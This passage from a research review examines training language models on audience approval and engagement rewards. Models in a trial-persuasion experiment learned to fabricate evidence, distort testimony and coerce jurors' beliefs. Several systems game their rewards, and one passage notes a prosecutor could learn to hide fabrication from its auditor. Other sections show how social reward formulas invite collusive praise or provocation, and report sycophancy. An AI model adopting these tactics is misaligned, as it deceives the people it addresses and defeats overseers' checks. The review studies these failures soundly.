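A larger gap is that no model was trained in the same way on posts picked at random. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of further training on social-media posts. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), models trained on Moltbook posts became less truthful on a standard test, but models trained on Reddit posts declined about as much. The researchers conclude that training on social-media content generally makes models less accurate. This may apply less to El and Zou's models, which trained on posts they had written themselves.

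Two of El and Zou's results suggest that the missing comparison matters. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, although the audience showed almost no preference for the new pitches over the old ones. The audience's approval is therefore very unlikely to have been the whole cause of the increase.

The other result is that rejection fine-tuning may have increased disinformation in Qwen's posts by more than the audience's choices can explain. Picking the better of two posts can at most roughly double the share that have a given feature. If 1.66 percent of posts contain an invented figure and every one of them beats its rival, about 3.3 percent of the winners will contain one. After fine-tuning on such winners, 3.97 percent of Qwen's posts did. This is only suggestive, because if the true starting rate was 2.70 percent,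 up to 5.3 percent of the winners could have contained an invented figure.

### Whether people would choose the same posts

El and Zou tested sales pitches from one of their trained models on people. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained model and one by the untrained model, and chose the one that made them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the simulated audience.

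El and Zou take this close match as strong evidence that success with a simulated audience carries over to people. It is good evidence for sales, although their significance test treats the 925 choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the probe had flagged 2.6 percent of this model's pitches as misleading, so the 49 pairs probably included only one or two. People must have preferred the trained model mostly for other reasons. The participants did not judge any social-media posts.

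Evidence on simulated audiences in general is mixed. El and Zou cite a study in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual results. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with 40 A/B tests, which show different versions of something to different users. The simulation picked the better version 75 to 80 percent of the time. However, its personas came from records of real people's behavior, unlike El and Zou's film characters, and the most important factor was whether those records came from a similar setting.

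*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reviews less encouraging results. In one study, agents with personas predicted reactions to posts less accurately than a simple program based on word frequencies. In another, simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. Adding personas may even reduce accuracy. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026), a panel of ten personas ranked headlines from experiments on the news site Upworthy less accurately than a prompt for one generic reader did.

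El and Zou point out that real users might also penalise fabrication, because they can draw on outside knowledge. Someone who had read that 78 people died in Quetta could reject or correct a post that put the toll at 80. The simulated readers could not do this, so the experiment may overstate how well invented facts would do on a real platform. Training on real clicks would test whether users penalise fabrication, though many real readers also see only the post.

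In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 real people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If people penalized inaccuracy, the penalty was too small to outweigh the gain in persuasiveness. They may not have been rewarding falsehood itself, because the persuasive models worked by supplying a lot of information, some of which was wrong. The conversations were also private, so no other reader could correct the models.

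El and Zou also defend simulated audiences on other grounds. If people start using AI assistants to shop for them, a sales agent's real audience will be another language model, so training against a simulated customer will closely match the conditions the agent later faces. The same would be true on a social network where agents do the voting. But a voting agent with web access could check a death toll, which GPT-4o-mini could not do in this experiment.

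### Rewarding a change of mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models on a task where fabrication is easier to identify. The task uses records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant is guilty. It receives a numbered list of the evidence, so any exhibit or witness it mentions that is not on the list is fabricated.

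After each turn, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly. Some jurors start at 50 percent, while "stubborn" ones start at 10 percent and demand strong evidence. The prosecutor's instructions include a request to be honest, but honesty does not affect the reward.

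Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly tries the task and training makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. Each round continues from the model the previous round produced, so a habit that raises the score can keep getting stronger. El and Zou chose among posts written by the untrained model and trained it once on the chosen ones.

The training made the models much more persuasive. Before it, the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-4B, moved stubborn jurors from 10 to 59 percent on average. After 100 rounds, it moved them to 96 percent. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 47 to 96 percent. Inventions also rose, from about one per trial to more than six.

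In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in evidence. It also claimed that only one of the men could get into the room where the bag was found, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. Then it told the juror that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90 percent. Wei and colleagues call this belief coercion, meaning that the model dictates the conclusion instead of arguing for it. Fabrication, distortion of real evidence and belief coercion were the tactics that increased most.

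The juror's instructions help to explain why fabrication worked so well. According to them, the prosecutor may hold back evidence, but "the evidence they do reveal is always true". A juror who believes this should find an invented confession convincing. Stubborn jurors seem to have encouraged fabrication more than neutral ones did, so scepticism may be little help if the sceptic demands specific proof but cannot check it. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B invented evidence in nearly every trial before a stubborn juror, compared with 73 percent before a neutral one.

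Honest tactics could work too. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 attempts to persuade a juror, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt used. Logical arguments were among the tactics most closely associated with success, as were fabrication, distortion and coercion. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could reinforce whichever tactics were easiest for the model.

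Some of the fabricated claims may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true according to the evidence. The models accepted false claims as true more often as training progressed, even though the claims invented late in training were the easiest to recognise as false. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own.

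After training on the trials, the models also made up more when playing a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient. None of these tasks involves writing for a public feed, where there is usually no complete list of facts to check a post against. Still, the results show that models rewarded for inventing things in one setting can start doing it more in others.

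### What reduced fabrication, and at what cost

Wei and colleagues first tried giving the prosecutor a prompt that defined 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before any reinforcement learning, the prompt reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6 percent for Qwen3-4B and 14 percent for Qwen3-8B. Training the models beforehand on examples of honest persuasion helped more. Examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, reduced forbidden tactics by 45 percent for Qwen3-4B and 16 percent for Qwen3-8B.

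Neither measure kept working once the models were trained only on how far they moved the juror. The models soon returned to forbidden tactics, although those that had seen GPT-5.4-mini's examples still behaved somewhat better. Sometimes a model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

Extra training in spotting fabrication did not help much either. The models became almost perfect at telling real evidence from invented evidence, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

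A penalty in the reward itself worked better. A language model acting as auditor checked each trial for the 11 forbidden tactics, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points for each one it used. Persuading a stubborn juror completely was worth 0.9 points, so a forbidden tactic increased the prosecutor's reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Over 200 rounds of training, the use of forbidden tactics fell by 57 percent for Qwen3-4B and 55 percent for Qwen3-8B.

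The tradeoff was a smaller gain in persuasiveness. With the penalty, the average shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27 and 26 percent during training. Without it, and with a simpler prompt, the shift grew by about 76 percent for Qwen3-4B and 132 percent for Qwen3-8B in half as many rounds.

Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave the best balance. Forbidden tactics fell by 72 percent for Qwen3-4B and 61 percent for Qwen3-8B, while persuasion improved by 31 and 49 percent. The examples probably helped by showing the models honest tactics that worked, which they had been slow to discover themselves. The larger Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern.

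The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced fabrication and distortion, perhaps partly because of its design. The auditor marks each tactic as used or unused for the whole trial, so the first invented witness incurs a 0.3-point penalty and any others add nothing to it. Penalizing each invention might work better if the auditor counted them reliably.

Any such penalty depends on the auditor's accuracy. Wei and colleagues had human annotators review its verdicts on 30 trials, some involving models trained with the penalty. The annotators agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts, but they saw the auditor's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The same Qwen model served as the juror, the auditor during training and the auditor in the final tests, so a prosecutor that had learned to hide fabrication from it would have looked honest in those tests.

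In these trials, the auditor could check every claim against the evidence list. The operator of a social platform rarely has such a list and may have to rely on other participants to notice a problem. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, agents can report one another for breaking the rules, and a report can lead to a ban.

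## Models trained on real clicks and reactions

In El and Zou's experiment, disinformation rose in one of the two models trained to please simulated readers. Training on real reactions replaces the reactions a language model simulates with records of what people did. This is harder to arrange because training needs scores for thousands of texts that nobody has seen. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, on records of past reactions and use it to score the new texts.

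### Turning click records into a reward

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on real clicks for a tool that helps advertisers write ads. The advertiser types an ad, the tool suggests rewrites, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Facebook then favours the versions that perform best.

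The click records came from an older feature that let advertisers test several of their own texts for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so any difference in click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) came from the text or from chance. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which yielded about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other.

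The reward model gives each text a score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of text A getting the higher click-through rate is as close as possible to

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead means about 73 percent. The team also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

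The finished reward model picked the better text in only about 57 percent of new pairs. Noise in the clicks explains some of the errors. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will get more clicks only a little over 60 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear wrong in about a third of such pairs.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* reports much higher accuracy, but on easier pairs. It used headline experiments from Upworthy and tested only pairs whose click rates clearly differed. An eight-billion-parameter model picked the winner 53.7 percent of the time when asked which headline it would click, and 86.5 percent after training on clicks. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model without that training, reached 72.1 percent.

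The untrained eight-billion-parameter model preferred headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less often. A writer trained on that model's approval might learn to ask more questions and lose readers. Click records correct this kind of mistake, but training on past behaviour raised accuracy to only about 56 percent at predicting which short video a user would watch for longer. The study tested the trained models only on prediction, not as a way to reward a writer.

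### The Facebook experiment

Meta's ad writer, AdLlama, started as a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model that Meta had already trained to imitate good ads. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it to maximise

reward score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length of the text),

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The drift penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it produced before. The length penalty counters a tendency to write ever longer ads. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an ad is true.

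After too much training, the reward scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The team used a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human ratings to help choose a version from before this happened.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. The main regression has one observation per advertiser and covers ads created during the test that sought an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test found no detectable change in the number of views.

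Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions also make the result on clicks harder to interpret, because Facebook favours the best-performing versions, and a wider choice could raise clicks even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average. But the 6.7 percent increase includes ads whose creators ignored the suggestions, so the effect on ads that used them may have been larger.

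The experiment measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and versions. The team did not report whether the ads were accurate, how many users complained, how many ads broke Facebook's policies or how the ads' style changed, so the study cannot show whether harm rose. Advertisers had to approve every text, which may have kept out some false claims about their products, but advertisers who profit from exaggeration have little reason to remove it.

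Clicks are also a proxy for what the advertisers wanted. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, but these are too rare to give a reliable signal. The researchers leave creativity, following an advertiser's instructions about tone, and variety across the platform to future work.

### Comparing posts from different accounts

Most developers who want to train a model on social-media posts have no experiments like Meta's to draw on. Each post appears once, from one account, to that account's followers. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, propose a way to learn from such data. The name is short for reinforcement learning from non-verified rewards. Their prototype, Walter, collects posts from the social network Bluesky that link to news articles. It starts from the articles and looks for posts about them, so it can compare how different people presented the same story. Each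 post gets an engagement score of

9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes.

Krishnan and Evans give reposts the most weight because they consider a repost the strongest endorsement. Their weight for replies is more doubtful, since Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X hardly reflected users' stated values.

These raw scores depend heavily on how many followers an account has. Walter therefore uses baseline normalisation, which compares a post with what its account usually gets by subtracting the average score of the account's last five posts with links. A post that scores 25 counts as +20 if its account's average is 5, while a post that scores 180 counts as −20 if its account's average is 200.

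A baseline of five posts is unreliable because one viral post can make the next few ordinary ones look like failures. Subtracting the baseline also favours large accounts. An account that averages 200 gets +40 for a post that does 20 percent better than usual, while an account that averages 5 would need nine times its usual score to get the same. Dividing by the baseline would avoid this, but it would make scores for very small accounts erratic. Krishnan and Evans acknowledge that the baseline does not remove the effects of posting time or of changes to the platform's algorithm.

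### Scoring a post that nobody has seen

A draft by the model has no likes to count. Publishing every draft would be impractical, since Walter's model writes eight per article at each step of training. Walter instead estimates a draft's reward from similar posts by people. It converts each text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the draft is to each past post. The reward, before any penalties, is

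the highest value of (similarity × success) among the past posts,

where success is the normalised engagement score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a draft has a similarity of 0.9 to a post with a success of 0.5, and a similarity of 0.6 to a post with a success of 1. The products are 0.45 and 0.6, so the draft's reward is 0.6. The more successful post determines the reward even though the draft resembles it less.

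Only the highest product counts, so a draft is not penalized for also resembling a post that failed. The method is also a poor check on accuracy, because a draft that copies a popular post but changes a death toll would probably still be very similar to it and earn nearly the same reward.

### Collapse and excessive penalties

Krishnan and Evans trained a very small model, with half a billion weights. The model writes eight drafts at a time, and training favours those that score above the group's average. In an early run, the drafts varied for about 80 steps and then grew more alike. After about 100 steps, all eight were identical and contained little more than the article's headline and link. Identical drafts earn identical rewards, so none scored above average and the model had nothing to learn from.

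Krishnan and Evans responded with penalties for drafts that resembled each other, repeated phrases or copied the prompt. The penalties could total 2.8 points, while the positive rewards ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8. The model began to reproduce its instructions instead of writing posts. Krishnan and Evans then cut the maximum combined penalty to 0.85. They recommend keeping it below half of the typical reward, but 0.85 is still above that limit.

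Relying on large penalties to deter exaggeration is a risk for any platform, because a model can also avoid them by writing almost nothing of interest. If every attempt at an interesting post risks a penalty, doing so may earn the highest reward.

### What the Bluesky prototype tested

Walter learned from real reactions, but only to posts that people had written. Krishnan and Evans did not test its own posts on Bluesky users. They compared the trained and untrained models on six headlines, and rated the trained model's posts higher for format (4.5 against 2.8 out of 5) and for "engagement quality", a judgement of how engaging the posts seemed (4.7 against 3.1). They also report that every post from the trained model was complete, although two of the six printed in the paper break off mid-sentence.

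Krishnan and Evans call the improvements significant in the abstract, but later describe them as qualitative observations that need proper testing. They still plan to post live, have people evaluate the posts, compare the method with simpler ones, and test whether the baseline and the similarity step each help.

Krishnan and Evans assessed only apparent engagement, completeness, repetition and format. They did not measure accuracy, complaints or policy violations, so this study cannot show whether harm rose either. The trained posts used many emojis, hashtags and exclamation marks. Given a made-up headline about new iPhone features, the trained model described a "Face ID 2.0" that the headline does not mention, and Krishnan and Evans praised the post's format and style. They warn that training on engagement alone can produce sensational posts, and they list clickbait among the problems with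 their first reward, but they give no figures.

### Later systems that also measured quality

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese search company Baidu, includes quality in the reward for a model that writes ads. The reward includes the predicted chance that a view will lead to a click and then a purchase or similar action, as well as scores for relevance, correctness and compliance. It penalises misleading claims and overused phrases. In live use, views led to a purchase or similar action 9.19 percent more often than with Baidu's previous system. However, the reward adds everything into a single score, so a high enough predicted chance of a purchase could in principle outweigh the penalty for a misleading claim.

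*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports a live test of AI-written search answers on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Users were more willing to spend time reading the new model's answers, and the rate of bad answers stayed very low. This is encouraging, but a search answer has a clearer purpose than a social post, and that purpose has less to do with attracting attention.

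The most detailed results come from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The reward came mainly from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies, and users' reactions were a secondary signal. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users engaged with them.

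Several measures of quality improved over the same series of versions. Unnecessary refusals fell from over 20 percent of replies to under 5 percent, violations of instructions fell from about 27 to 16 percent, and preachy replies became less common. Engagement can therefore increase without making everything else worse, at least when developers monitor and correct other qualities along the way. But these measures do not cover how often the characters told users something false. The last version before the launch also scored lower than the model it came from on tests of general knowledge (79.5 against 83.6 percent) and advanced mathematics (50.5 against 68 percent).

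Version 12 shows that a reward model can fail even at predicting engagement. The reward model scored version 12's replies to users' messages higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually large margin, yet active users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65 percent as a warning that the new version has learned to exploit errors in the reward.

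The emojis may not have come from the reward alone. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues also decided not to use users' reactions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and rarely gave one to a useful clarifying question. A model that predicts thumbs-up would therefore tend to reward flattery and long answers. The team used these predictions only to help choose example replies for training.

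*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a similar problem with "love" reactions to Meta's AI assistant. Its reward model learned from a million conversations, 100,000 of which contained such a reaction. Users often gave them to factual answers that seemed correct and to encouraging messages. But the reward model gave high scores to warm, emotional replies, many of them farewells, and was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

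## Rewards written to make agents sociable

Meta's researchers estimated the value of reactions people had already left. A designer can also start from the reasons people use social media and write a reward for each. *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) did this for a simulated discussion of climate change. Its agents score points for conversation, new topics, popular posts, mentions and friendly messages. The researchers wanted the agents to behave like real users so that policymakers could try out moderation rules on a simulation first, and they did not treat accuracy as a goal in itself.

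### The five rewards

In each round an agent takes *N* actions. It can post publicly, comment on a post, send a direct message or do nothing. The agents then vote on one another's posts and comments. Each reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the designer sets its weight, β.

The social interaction reward is

(1 − β) × *S*/*N* + β × *R*/*D*,

where *S* is the number of comments and direct messages the agent sends, *R* is the number it receives, and *D* is the number that all agents send in that round. An agent controls *S* but has little influence over *R*/*D*. Each message has one recipient, so with 30 agents the average share received is 1/30, however lively the discussion gets.

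The information-seeking reward is

(1 − β) × *T*/*K* + β × *E*/log *K*,

where *K* is the number of topics on the platform and *T* is the number in the agent's feed that it has not seen before. *E* is the entropy of the feed, a measure of how evenly its items are spread over the topics. It is zero if every item has the same topic and log *K* if all *K* topics are equally common. A feed split evenly between two of four topics scores half of the maximum.

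The self-presentation reward combines the volume of posting with the votes the posts receive:

(1 − β) × *P*/*N* + β × *F*,

where *P* is the number of posts and

*F* = ½ × (1 + tanh((likes − dislikes) / (*P* × number of other agents))).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. An agent with no votes or no posts has an *F* of one half.

The coordination reward increases with *M*, the number of posts and comments that mention the agent by name. It also increases when the agent replies to those who sent it direct messages in the previous round.

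The emotional support reward depends on the comments and direct messages an agent receives. Each has a sentiment score from −1 (hostile) to 1 (supportive). If *W* is the sum of the positive scores and *H* is the sum of the negative ones with the minus signs removed, the reward is

½ × (1 + (*W* + β*H*) / (*W* + |β|*H* + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Here β can be negative. At −1, the reward is roughly *W*/(*W* + *H*), the friendly share of all the feeling directed at the agent.

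The total is a weighted average of the five:

λ₁ × social interaction + λ₂ × information seeking + λ₃ × self-presentation + λ₄ × coordination + λ₅ × emotional support,

where the λs add up to 1. One agent can care mostly about popularity and another mostly about support.

### Volume against votes

Suppose one of 30 agents has three actions and a self-presentation β of 0.5. It writes two posts and one comment, and the posts get a total of 20 likes and 6 dislikes. The volume part is 2/3. The net gain of 14 likes is 7 per post out of a possible 29, so *F* is ½ × (1 + tanh(7/29)), or 0.62. The reward is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.62, or about 0.64.

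The table compares this with other ways the agent could have spent the round.

| Posts and votes | Volume | *F* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three posts, no votes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two posts, 20 likes and 6 dislikes | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| One post, liked by all 29 others | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Three posts, each disliked by all 29 others | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| No posts | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

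Setting β to 0.5 as a fair compromise between quantity and quality mostly rewards quantity. Three posts that everyone ignores then earn more than one post that everyone likes, and three posts that everyone dislikes earn almost as much as the popular one. The popular post earns more than the three ignored ones only if β is above about 0.64, and a post with a more ordinary net gain of 10 likes needs a β above 0.80.

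### How the agent learns its score

The model's weights never change. Before each round, the program gives the agent its latest reward scores, the definitions of the rewards and how much each counts. The prompt also includes the agent's best round so far, a summary of what it did in that round, and a statement that the agent's only goal is to increase the rewards it values most.

The prompt then explains how to earn these rewards. If self-presentation matters, the agent should include at least one post and end it with a clear question. If emotional support matters, it should set the tone of its comments and messages to "supportive" to draw supportive replies. An agent that becomes friendlier may therefore be following an instruction rather than learning from its scores. It may also just repeat its best round, much as the models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments copied earlier attempts regardless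 of their scores.

In half of the comparison, the agent also gets advice from a coach, which is another prompt. This prompt lists the agent's recent partners and topics, and ranks its rewards by how far they are below their target levels. It asks for three to five one-sentence tips, each naming an action, a topic, a tone and a target, which can be the most-liked post. When coordination is the aim, each tip also states whether to invite the other user to mention the agent back. The agent must follow each tip unless it is impossible.

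### What changed over fifteen rounds

Schneider and colleagues ran 30 agents for 15 rounds, with up to three actions per agent per round, for a maximum of 1,350 actions. All the agents used GPT-4o mini and had personas based on real Facebook posts. The main comparison is between agents with and without a coach. Both groups had the rewards, so it measures the effect of the coaching but not of the rewards.

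Scores generally rose in both groups. Information seeking was the easiest reward to earn, and scores for emotional support were comparatively high. Social interaction and coordination were harder because they depend on what other agents do. Coaching sped up early progress on some rewards, but by the end it had clearly helped only with coordination and emotional support. The researchers call the overall gains modest and show the scores as curves, without exact values.

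Part of the rise can probably be explained without learning. Agents know nobody in the first round and have to post publicly, so social interaction starts at zero and goes up as soon as anyone comments. Information seeking depends on what the feed contains, which the agent does not choose.

The paper gives no counts of posts, comments or messages, so it is unclear whether agents began to post more or reply more. The researchers also did not measure writing style. The emotional support score comes closest to measuring tone, and they attribute its high level to most agents being generally positive.

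Each agent has a tie to every other agent, with a strength from 0 to 1 that starts at zero. Contact can strengthen a tie, and a round without contact weakens it. The researchers tried two ways of setting the size of the increase, one using a formula based on new topics, likes, reciprocity and tone, and the other prompting the model to rate the latest exchange from 0 to 5. They then counted ties above a chosen threshold as connections and compared the resulting network with published figures for real social networks.

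The ratings produced more realistic networks than the formula did. Three measures were more often within or near the ranges found in real networks: how many pairs were connected, how often an agent's contacts knew each other, and how many steps separated two agents. With both methods, though, almost every agent belonged to a single connected group, and the communities within it were less distinct than in real networks. Coaching increased the median number of connections per agent, as expected, since the coach's instructions call for a variety of partners.

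A connection can also be unfriendly, because a dislike counts as contact and contact never weakens a tie. Two agents that once got on well will lose their tie if they stop talking, but will keep it at full strength if they only give each other's posts dislikes.

### Posting more, mutual praise and avoiding arguments

Schneider and colleagues do not report any agent exploiting the rewards, and the modest gains suggest that GPT-4o mini was not very good at maximising them. The formulas still show which behaviours would earn high rewards for a more capable agent, or for a model trained on these scores.

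| Reward | Does posting or messaging more help? | Does mutual praise help? | Does avoiding disagreement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | Yes, through comments and messages | Only by keeping a conversation going | No, an argument counts just as much |
| Information seeking | No | No | No |
| Self-presentation | Yes, through posts | Yes, through likes | Yes, through fewer dislikes |
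| Coordination | Yes, through replies to messages | Yes, if it includes mentions | No |
| Emotional support | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, if β is negative |

Combining the social interaction and self-presentation rewards does not prevent an agent from flooding the platform with posts if the two rewards have equal λs and equal βs. Posts earn nothing under social interaction and comments earn nothing under self-presentation, but under the combined reward one more post adds exactly as much volume credit as one more comment. The agent can divide its three actions however it likes and loses this credit only by staying silent, so it has a reason to write something even when it has nothing useful to add.

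Agents that praise one another gain much more reward from messages than from likes. If five agents agree to like all of one another's posts, each post gains four likes, which adds only about 0.03 to the self-presentation reward when β is 0.5. One mildly kind message, with no hostile ones, raises the emotional support reward from one half to nearly 1. That reward depends on the balance of positive and negative sentiment, and hardly at all on the amount, so twenty warm messages would do no better than one.

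Two agents could therefore spend every round privately complimenting each other. They would get nearly full marks for emotional support, full marks for the "sent" part of social interaction, and credit for replying under coordination, without contributing to the public discussion. The voting prompt may also encourage favours between friends, because it includes the agent's relationship with each author and a statement that the agent's votes will influence its own future rewards. In fact, none of the five formulas counts the votes an agent casts.

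The information-seeking reward is harder for an agent to manipulate alone, but a group could do it by relabelling topics. The agents may invent topics, so "carbon taxes" and "taxing carbon" would count as two unless the program merged them. A false claim on a new topic also earns the same reward as a true one.

### When hostility costs no more than silence

An agent that nobody writes to has *W* and *H* at zero, which gives it an emotional support reward of one half. Whether an attacked agent scores differently depends on β. If β is negative, an agent that receives only hostile messages scores close to 0, worse than the ignored agent. If β is zero, *H* drops out of the formula and both agents score one half. If β is positive, hostile messages count as much as friendly ones, and any message with a clear tone brings the reward close to 1.

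Setting β to zero treats isolation and hostility as equally bad, which gives agents an incentive to provoke. Suppose an inflammatory post draws ten replies with a sentiment of −0.8 and one reply from a sympathiser with a sentiment of 0.5. The attacks don't reduce the reward, and the one kind reply earns almost the full amount, about twice what a quiet agent gets. With β at −1, the same post would earn only 0.06. The prompt discourages provocation by instructing agents to be supportive, but an agent that had learned that provocation is rewarded would have a reason to ignore that instruction.

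According to Schneider and colleagues, messages dominated by one kind of sentiment score near 1, while a balanced mixture scores about one half. But no value of β in the formula produces both results for hostile messages as well as friendly ones. A positive β gives a balanced mixture a score near 1, and a negative β gives pure hostility a score near 0. A designer who reuses the formula should first test it on a few invented conversations.

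A negative β removes the incentive to provoke people, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid saying anything they might dislike. In a discussion of climate change, correcting a popular false claim is likely to draw some hostile replies, and none of the five rewards gives the agent credit for being right.

Language models may already tend to agree too readily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy between agents as agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task, such as when a debater abandons a correct answer to match another agent's wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this sycophancy largely to training on human preferences, which discourages confrontation. It cites earlier work in which sycophancy made groups of agents agree too early and answer less accurately than a single agent. Those experiments show how models can behave under social pressure,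 but they used debates with correct answers, so they don't show how often models would behave this way in a feed.

A supportive tone can reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on warmer versions of ordinary chatbot replies. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as before or better, so further training alone does not explain the added errors.

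Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing two models to be warm, which is closer to the sociable agents' situation. Accuracy fell by less, and less consistently, though errors still rose by as much as 14 points. The effect on short public posts could be smaller, because people reading a feed may not have asked the agent a question or confided in it.

### Training on several social goals at once

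*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a composite social reward to update the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on role-played conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as getting a good price. GPT-4o rated how much each remark helped with that goal, with the relationship and with gaining knowledge, and the reward was the average of the three ratings.

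Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the model's goal score from 7.21 to 7.81 out of 10 when GPT-4o was the judge. Most of that gain disappeared when people did the scoring, with the average rising only from 5.80 to 5.89. Yu and colleagues argue that their model was not exploiting the judge, because its gains held up with five judge models and five conversation partners. The human ratings partly support this, since people also scored the model above an earlier method, which received 5.41.

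Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every character in similar conversations. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, including goal completion, the relationship and adherence to social rules, and the combined score became the reward. The trained model sought compromise and expressed empathy more than the original, even when the characters' goals conflicted.

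One of its compromises shows how such a reward can go wrong. A character who wants fried chicken tells a friend who is trying to eat healthily that they can have it tonight, and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the promise can improve the score without the model having to keep it. On a platform where the same accounts interact repeatedly, a later penalty for broken promises could remove this advantage.

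The training also produced cruder failures, such as turns in which the model repeated its instructions or mixed languages. These turns could still earn rewards because a good ending gave credit to everything said before it. Jiang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5 check every turn and cancel the credit for bad ones, and they stopped training when too many turns failed. They report that severe reward hacking easily ruined the training without such measures, and that the measures did not solve the problem.

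## Moltbook: upvotes on a social network of agents

Schneider and colleagues' program showed every agent its latest scores before it acted. On Moltbook, a public website where agents post, comment and vote, a post can collect hundreds of upvotes without the number ever entering its author's prompt. So if an agent's posts change after a popular one, the votes are only one possible cause.

### How the site works

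Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, and people can only watch. Agents write in topic communities called submolts, comment, follow one another, and vote posts and comments up or down. Votes count towards the author's karma. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also have other work, for example as personal assistants or coding tools.

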